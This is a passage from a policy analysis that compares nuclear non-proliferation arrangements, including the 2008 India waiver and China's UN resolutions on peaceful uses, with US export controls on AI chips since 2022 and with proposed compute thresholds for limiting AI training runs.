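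The exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules. Goodman dates the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1974, after the test, and its first published guidelines to 1977. An older body, the Zangger Committee, already listed the equipment that needs safeguards under Article III, but France had stayed out because it was not then an NPT party. The new group included France, and its guidelines required buyers to formally promise not to use imports to make any nuclear explosive, which removed the ambiguity that India had used. The guidelines also asked suppliers to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

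The group tightened the rules again in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme. It began to control equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and required non-nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards before they could buy reactors or fuel. The safeguards requirement shut India out of most nuclear trade, since it would not open its weapons plants to inspectors.

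These rules gave developing countries a second complaint about discrimination. The NPT divides states by whether they had tested a weapon, and the suppliers added a division between states that write the export rules and states that have to meet them. Goodman finds little empirical evidence that the controls infringe anyone's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and says most countries accept that the guidelines support the treaty's aims. Goodman may be right about the trade, but that doesn't answer the objection to having no say in the rules.

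India tested again in May 1998 and this time called the devices weapons. Three years earlier the NPT's parties had extended the treaty indefinitely, which Indian officials saw as making the division between nuclear-weapon states and other states permanent. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister soon after the tests, called the system "nuclear apartheid". In a letter to President Clinton, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified the tests by citing a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962, meaning China.

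Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. The Security Council, with China voting in favour, condemned both countries' tests and restated that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Vajpayee had already told parliament that this status was not for others to grant.

### The 2008 waiver

The United States changed its policy first. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would open civil nuclear trade between their countries. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology.

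Under the separation plan, 14 of India's 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, would come under safeguards by 2014. India left out the other eight, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium. It also decided for itself whether future reactors would count as civilian. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or would have been because of earlier contracts, so the plan added eight reactors to those under safeguards.

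The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so all 45 members at the time had to agree to exempt India from the 1992 condition. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out, and China also expressed doubts late in the talks. The group agreed on 6 September 2008, after India had publicly repeated its pledge not to test. The waiver allows trade only with India's safeguarded civilian facilities. Some members had wanted it to end automatically if India tested again, but the text provides only for consultation. American law would normally end American co-operation after a test.

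Supporters of the deal argued that 34 years of exclusion had failed to reverse India's weapons programme and had kept inspectors out of most of its reactors. They also pointed out that India, unlike China and Pakistan, had not helped other countries towards a bomb. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal on similar grounds. India needed electricity, and in 2008 a uranium shortage kept its reactors running at about half capacity. The Bush administration also supported the deal because it saw India as a counterweight to China, a reason unrelated to non-proliferation.

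Critics replied that the same shortage was a reason to refuse, because India could save more of its own uranium for weapons if it could import fuel for its power stations. Some argued that this would put the United States in breach of Article I, which forbids it to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. India is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even though it has nuclear weapons. The administration answered that supplying safeguarded fuel for civilian reactors did not assist a weapons programme.

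The waiver also contradicted the NPT parties' agreement, made when they extended the treaty in 1995, that new supply arrangements should require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. Members without weapons had met that condition to get access, but India got access without meeting it. India also did not have to sign the test-ban treaty or stop producing material for bombs. Sokolski, a critic of the deal, lists India among the countries most opposed to formal agreements on both subjects. He also reports that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea called for similar treatment.

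The later record is mixed. India bought uranium from several countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, and its reactors ran more of the time, but by the end of 2025 no American company had begun to build a reactor there. Outside estimates of India's arsenal rose from 60–70 warheads around the time of the waiver to about 180 in early 2025. Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 without a waiver, so India's growth alone is weak support for the critics. Imported uranium may have made that growth easier, but these totals are not enough to establish that it did.

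The fear of further exceptions was partly justified. In 2010 China confirmed plans to sell Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that the sale was covered by an agreement made before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States objected, but the group did not stop the sale. India applied to join the group in 2016. China had once denounced the NPT as a fraud, but it now kept India out by insisting that new members should first have signed the treaty.

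### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

China also uses the treaty to criticise export controls on other technology. Since 2021 it has sponsored four General Assembly resolutions called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". Huang, a journalist at the *South China Morning Post*, described the 2021 text as the first arms control resolution China had proposed.

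The third version is the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024). It recognises the "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. "Inalienable right" and "fullest possible exchange" come from Article IV of the NPT, but Article IV refers only to the treaty's parties, not to "all States". It also uses "inalienable" for the right to develop nuclear energy, not for the right to take part in exchange.

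The resolution extends the right beyond nuclear energy and to states that have accepted no treaty restraint, but adds that nobody should abuse the right for proliferation. Its preamble also states a preference for "non-discriminatory" agreements. The NPT would be hard to describe that way, because it divides states into two classes.

Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, the resolution is a recommendation, and it urges states to drop only those restrictions that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". The NPT obliges its parties to facilitate nuclear exchange, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar obligations. No treaty creates such an obligation for AI chips, so a government could restrict chip exports and still claim to be following the resolution.

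The number of votes in favour rose from 78 in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, when 53 states voted against and 24 abstained. According to an analysis from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), the last increase came from 15 states that had not supported the 2022 text, including Brazil and Colombia, while four earlier supporters did not vote in favour again. Brazil voted in favour although it had just chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Argentina, another member of the group, went from abstaining to voting against. India abstained in all three votes.

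The complaints in the text became sharper between 2022 and 2024, but the demands became milder. In 2022 the Assembly noted that undue restrictions "persist". By 2024 it called them "increasing" and objected to "unilateral coercive measures". But in 2022 it had said that export control groups should be open to all states, and in 2024 it asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive", in line with their mandates.

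Many governments see the resolutions as a response to American controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States defends those controls by arguing that China's policy of "military–civil fusion" lets its armed forces benefit from civilian technology. SIPRI thinks the controls are part of the explanation, but that China also drew on wider grievances, especially among developing countries, about sanctions and national export rules.

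Western governments object that common export rules build the confidence that makes trade in sensitive goods possible. Some also say there is no evidence that the controls measurably slow development, and cite studies in which countries that adopt export controls trade more in high technology. That correlation is weak support, because a country that already trades heavily in high technology has more reason to adopt controls. SIPRI found that the UN debates in 2024 added little evidence on either side. SIPRI also describes export controls as one of many obstacles to technology transfer, and says sanctions often matter more.

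SIPRI saw few signs that the resolutions had disrupted the work of the export control groups, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had damaged far more. It sees a greater danger that developing countries will stop writing the groups' standards into their own laws. The standards are not binding, so they depend on governments choosing to use them.

The General Assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. At the committee stage a month earlier, China's foreign ministry had said that the text urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Xinhua reported that after the final vote, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun linked the resolution to AI, saying that rapid progress in AI and other new technologies was widening the gap between rich and poor countries. He also accused unnamed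 governments of abusing export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

China has meanwhile expanded its own controls. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of rare earths and other critical materials, often going well beyond what the multilateral groups recommend, according to a 2026 SIPRI analysis. In December 2024, the month of the third resolution, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use goods to military users in Japan, after remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister. The Chinese government sees no contradiction, since it presents its controls as protecting national security, the same reason the United States gives for restricting chips.

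China's opposition to export controls therefore depends on the technology. China has been a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004 and helps revise the group's rules. But suppliers refuse to sell it advanced chips, and there it makes much the same argument that India made about reactors.

### What earned recognition, and what it cost

China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a weapon before the treaty's cutoff date. Its long hostility to the treaty and its help to Pakistan made no difference. The rule was workable because conduct did not count, so governments never had to agree on who deserved nuclear weapons. This also means that a state that missed the date cannot gain the status through good conduct. India's supporters praised its export record for years, but this could at most help it win an exemption from the suppliers' rules.

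No state has left the treaty over India's waiver, but the resentment shows when the nuclear-weapon states ask the others to accept more restrictions. Brazil has declined to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and in its 2008 defence strategy it ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no state that has the weapons has joined it.

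The waiver for India probably hurt the treaty's claim to fairness more than the cutoff date did. The date at least applied to every state equally, and the parties accepted it when they signed. The suppliers exempted only India, which the United States wanted as a partner, after asking every other non-nuclear-weapon state to open all its facilities to inspection.

An AI agreement could not easily copy the 1967 rule. A completed training run produces no signal like the tremor from a nuclear test, so governments would have to agree on what counts as having the dangerous capability before they could choose a date.

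## US chip export rules since 2022: which chips, for which countries

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. It has revised the rules repeatedly since then, and they are the closest thing yet to a working system for granting and denying compute. The US government writes the rules alone, without a treaty, and also applies them to chips made in other countries with American technology, including nearly every advanced chip from TSMC.

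### How the rules measure a chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its speed, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800, and its link to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Links matter because thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, the usual training chip of the time, met both thresholds, with a speed score of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

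A year later the Commerce Department's export control office dropped the link test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could do in a second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

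The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. It used the two measures to define two categories:

| Category | A chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| Strict control | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| Lighter control | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density 3.2 to 5.92 |

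Exporters had to notify the bureau before shipping data-centre chips in the lighter category to China, but might not need a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Its logic covers 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4.

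### Chips designed to stay under the limits

Nvidia redesigned its chips for China after each rule. In response to the 2022 rule it sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost the same processing speed as the originals. The 2023 rule caught both. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's with much of its processing power switched off:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

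Density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The lighter control started at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for slower chips, so Nvidia's H20 fell just outside it.

| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | When it first needed a licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
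| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | From its launch |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | From its launch |

Nvidia reduced only the specifications that each rule measured. In the H20, it restored the fast chip-to-chip link that the H800 lacked, and the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does. A chip running a trained model often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them, so the H20 was much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

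### Is a weaker chip a peaceful chip?

Uranium enriched to 4.5 percent cannot explode, no matter how much of it a state collects. Chip speed has no similar threshold, because a state can build a fast computer by combining enough slow chips.

The trillion-parameter training run described earlier would take 26 days on 100,000 H100s. About 670,000 H20s could finish it in the same time if they ran as efficiently. They would use nearly four times as much electricity, cost more, and probably lose more time to communication between chips and breakdowns, but a rich state can pay to overcome these handicaps. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024, with the combined processing speed of some 150,000 H100s.

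DeepSeek's V3 model is direct evidence that the weaker chips can train advanced models. The Chinese company reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a rival to the leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had rewritten low-level software to make better use of the slow links between chips.

The bureau added the density test because a buyer could otherwise get round the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". It also said that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use the chips in its lighter category to train large AI systems.

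A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a slow chip is like an old centrifuge. The 2015 deal with Iran limited both the type and the number of centrifuges, whereas the 2022 and 2023 chip rules limited only the type of chip.

In reply to a comment on the 2022 rule, the bureau wrote that China's policy of military–civil fusion had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes. The rules already banned sales to military users, but officials doubted that they could tell who those users were. They therefore limited the speed of the chips that could be sold, which slows hospital research as much as missile design. The bureau never claimed that chips below the limit were only for peaceful use.

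### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to sales. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a "back door", which Nvidia denied. Officials also pressed companies not to buy the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

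In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now promised to consider each application on its merits if the sale met several conditions:

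- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and is already on sale in the United States.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of shipments to American customers.
- The sale does not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples in the United States before export to confirm the chip's specifications.
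- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps barred users from reaching the chips remotely, and the sale is not for military use.

The limits closely fit two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000. A tariff text from the same month, reproduced by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), covers chips in two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one around each product. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the H200s travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Officials seem to have decided which chips to allow and then set the limits to fit them. The TPP limit of 21,000 corresponds only to what American companies were selling, unlike uranium enrichment levels of 4.5 percent and 90 percent, which correspond to use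 in a reactor and a bomb.

The stated aim also differs from that of safeguards. The bureau wrote that the conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The rule is therefore meant to preserve a US lead, and its limit must rise as American chips improve, or China will have less and less reason to buy. The only physical inspection the rule requires takes place before the chips leave, whereas IAEA inspectors do most of their work after delivery.

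In April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Other supporters of chip sales to China hoped that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to switch to Huawei's. Opponents replied that compute was the main thing Chinese AI companies lacked. Selling chips to keep China reliant on them resembles the American policy that made Sweden dependent on imported reactor fuel, but China, unlike Sweden, foresaw the dependence. In July 2026 the United States was licensing more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

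The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. China approved imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. There were few places to put them, because the January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Hong Kong is outside the mainland and counts as part of China under American export rules, but it lacked the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

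*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that at the end of August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, enough for a single owner to complete the trillion-parameter training run in just over a month. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China and expected no further sales. At the start of December 2026 China was getting no new H200s from Nvidia, although the American government had approved the trade.

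### The AI Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries

The 2022 rule applied to China and Macau. In 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. It expected to approve most sales to these countries, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company or the country was under an American arms embargo.

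In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have divided the whole world into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Almost no limits |
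| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the UAE | A national cap, with several ways to exceed it |
| Macau and countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Presumption of refusal |

Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Unlike the earlier rules, this cap limited the quantity of compute, much as the Iran deal had limited the number of centrifuges. The Bureau of Industry and Security set up an online dashboard for the country allocations.

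Small orders did not count towards the cap. Under this exemption, one buyer could import chips with a total TPP of 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

The largest allowances went to approved data-centre operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created this status three months earlier for companies that passed a detailed review, and the Diffusion Rule split it in two. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), "universal" status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and "national" status was for companies from anywhere except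 Macau and the embargoed countries. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that a universal operator could build in most of the world under a single authorisation, while a national operator needed an authorisation for specified locations.

Universal operators had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the first group of countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. National operators could build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Both had to meet US government cybersecurity standards, guard their sites, report to the bureau and admit US officials. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, because a stolen or exported model would have made a cap on chips less useful.

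This rule was the closest the United States has come to the NPT's exchange, because a country or company could get more chips by accepting security conditions and inspection. But it did not require anyone to give up a dangerous use of AI. Its conditions were meant to stop chips and models from reaching China and other embargoed countries, and to keep most of the computing power among allies.

Countries in the middle group also had a grievance similar to India's about the NPT. The US used its own judgement to sort countries under the Diffusion Rule, whereas the NPT sorts them by a cutoff date. The US left Poland, a NATO member, and Israel, a close partner, off the list of 18. A country could negotiate a larger cap, but the rule set no criteria for joining the first group.

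In May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have taken effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, objecting to the burden on American companies and to the demotion of dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including the control on model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Although the administration had rejected ranking countries in general, the new rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau feared that buyers there would pass chips to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

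### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

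If G42's 100,000 chips a year were all B200s, each year's chips would have a total TPP of 3.6 billion. That is more than four times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the whole country over three years. G42 might have qualified for a larger allowance as a national operator under that rule, but it would have used that up in its second year.

The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest GB300 chips. It attached security and reporting requirements but published few details. Microsoft received separate licences for its own data centres in the UAE.

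The Emirates, in turn, promised to invest in American data centres on the same scale as those they built at home, and to align their national security rules with American ones. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its Chinese investments to satisfy the US government.

American companies would operate most of the chips, so the United States would keep some practical control over them, as the nuclear powers would have over peaceful nuclear explosives under Article V of the NPT. But the chips would be in the UAE, whose government could in principle seize them.

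### Chip licences and nuclear co-operation agreements

American law requires a formal agreement with another government before companies can export reactors or fuel to it. Lawyers call these "123 agreements", after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets their terms. The UAE's agreement of 2009 is one. Its chip purchases rest on much less:

| | Nuclear co-operation agreement | Chip licence |
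|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | The buyer's government | Mainly the companies, sometimes with assurances from the government |
| Main promises | No explosive or military use, and no enrichment, reprocessing or transfer of American-supplied material without consent | No military use, no access for barred users, and no transfer without permission |
| Who inspects | The IAEA, with a right to American checks if it cannot | American officials and auditors, and the companies themselves |
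| After a breach | The United States can end supplies and demand the return of material and equipment | The United States can fine or prosecute companies, revoke licences and end supplies |
| Who approves | The president, after which Congress can object | The Commerce Department and other agencies |

The nuclear agreement also gives the buyer some protection. It usually lasts for decades, and the IAEA answers to many governments, so a buyer can cite its findings if the supplier accuses it unfairly. A chip buyer depends on an agency that has reversed its policy several times since 2022, so a government in that position has good reason to want a second supplier.

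The weakest part of a US chip licence is the remedy for a breach. A nuclear supplier's right to demand its equipment back would be hard to enforce, but the supplier can also stop deliveries of fuel, which chips do not need. The November 2026 rule required data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale to obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat has some force because chips improve quickly. The B200, released about two years after the H100, has more than twice its total processing performance (TPP).

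The Emirates gave up enrichment in their nuclear bargain and business with China in their chip bargain. Neither they nor the Saudis promised to limit what models they train, so neither is a restrained party. Their duty is closer to the NPT's ban on passing weapons to others than to its ban on acquiring them.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. The best-known estimate, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, Center for a New American Security), is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, their combined processing speed was nearly that of the million H20s that Nvidia sold legally. The United States had no register of where exported chips were, which could have helped narrow this range, whereas the IAEA can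 account for declared uranium by the kilogram.

Court cases establish a much lower minimum. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the legal sale of H200s to China, American prosecutors said they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Nvidia had said earlier that year that there was no evidence of diversion. Another case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the Megaspeed investigation and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

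Chinese companies often had no need to smuggle chips, because they could legally rent them abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a data centre in Indonesia. The chips never entered China, but the company could bring home the models it trained on them. In 2023 the bureau had described Chinese use of foreign data centres, but it did not restrict it until three years later.

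A rule of November 2026 restricts remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with a total TPP above 12 million, with linked data centres counted as one.

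The threshold of twelve million is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster that size would take more than nine years to finish the trillion-parameter training run. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a company from training a large model on one such cluster, but a company could still rent several unconnected clusters for smaller jobs, including inference. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer who wants to hide a Chinese parent company can create subsidiaries faster than the bureau can investigate them.

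### How many chips China can make

When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls in 2023, it acknowledged that they might help Chinese chipmakers win customers. It said it had targeted items that China needed and could not make itself. The controlled items fit that description better in 2022 than they do now.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reached customers in 2025, has about four fifths of an H100's processing speed. To make up for the weaker chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of them. It outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period by about two thirds but uses roughly four times the electricity.

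Producing enough chips has been the harder problem for Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States has restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's total output of computing power would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and fall further behind in 2027. Such forecasts depend heavily on guesses about what share of SMIC's chips work.

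Some of Huawei's early supply came from outside China. Analysts concluded in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's AI chips, after another company ordered them without revealing the real customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under strict control. A manufacturer can overcome the presumption with a specification from a designer the bureau trusts, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The manufacturer or an approved packaging company can check the transistor count without knowing who ordered the chip or why.

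By August 2026 Chinese chips had taken over China's domestic market, according to James, who judged that the H200 had arrived too late. This is weak evidence that China has enough compute, because its government was limiting imports and the United States was withholding better chips. It is stronger evidence that the United States has limited leverage. China is turning away most of the H200s it could buy, which suggests it will accept less computing power for now to depend less on American suppliers. An offer of more chips is therefore unlikely to persuade it to accept limits on how it uses them.

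## Limits on training runs: can dangerous computation be told from harmless?

Buyers can get around a limit on chip speed by combining slow chips into a fast cluster, so many writers would instead limit the computation used in training. Anyone could use chips for inference and small training runs, but nobody could use more than a set number of FLOP to train a model. The rule would stop only very large runs, and hospitals and chatbot companies could keep using existing models. This is probably the strongest candidate for a line between peaceful and dangerous compute.

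### The thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer can contest this, but unless it succeeds, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also describes a lower threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, which treat 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose AI if it can generate language, images or video.

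The United States first used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a threshold in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. The act's strictest requirements apply to developers that cross the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the National Law Review. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but an analysis for the California Assembly notes that the bill sets no standard for how well they do it. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

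None of these laws bans a training run. Treaty proposals are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Lawmakers chose to base limits on compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because such limits exempt anyone who cannot afford a large run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that tests of a finished model can find only the dangers that testers think to look for. A compute limit applies before the model exists and does not depend on anyone predicting what the model will be able to do.

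Both thresholds were based on the state of the industry. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the European threshold covered the best models of the time and the American one would cover the next generation. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at either threshold, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

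A rough compute threshold is good enough for a disclosure law, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some extra paperwork. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about risks before writing stricter rules. California has begun to move toward such rules. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards. An agreement that traded chips for restraint would need a much more precise threshold, because the threshold would separate what a state may do from what it has promised not to do.

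### Twenty-nine days from permitted to forbidden

Suppose a country has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and uses it to run chatbots. If its operators switch to training and achieve 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster does

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in

10<sup>26</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

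The operators only have to load different software, and unlike enrichment, the switch leaves no altered material for inspectors to measure.

Inspectors would have to notice the change, and governments would have to respond, before the 29 days were up. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a system detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it gives information but no warning.

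The time available also shrinks as training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a year from now the same capability would take a sixth of the computation, about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the cluster could finish in about five days. The table extends the calculation to smaller clusters.

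| Chips | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Days for the same capability a year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 48 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2,894 | 482 | 80 |

Two years from now, 1,000 chips could do in less than three months what would take them eight years today. A government could easily overlook a cluster of that size.

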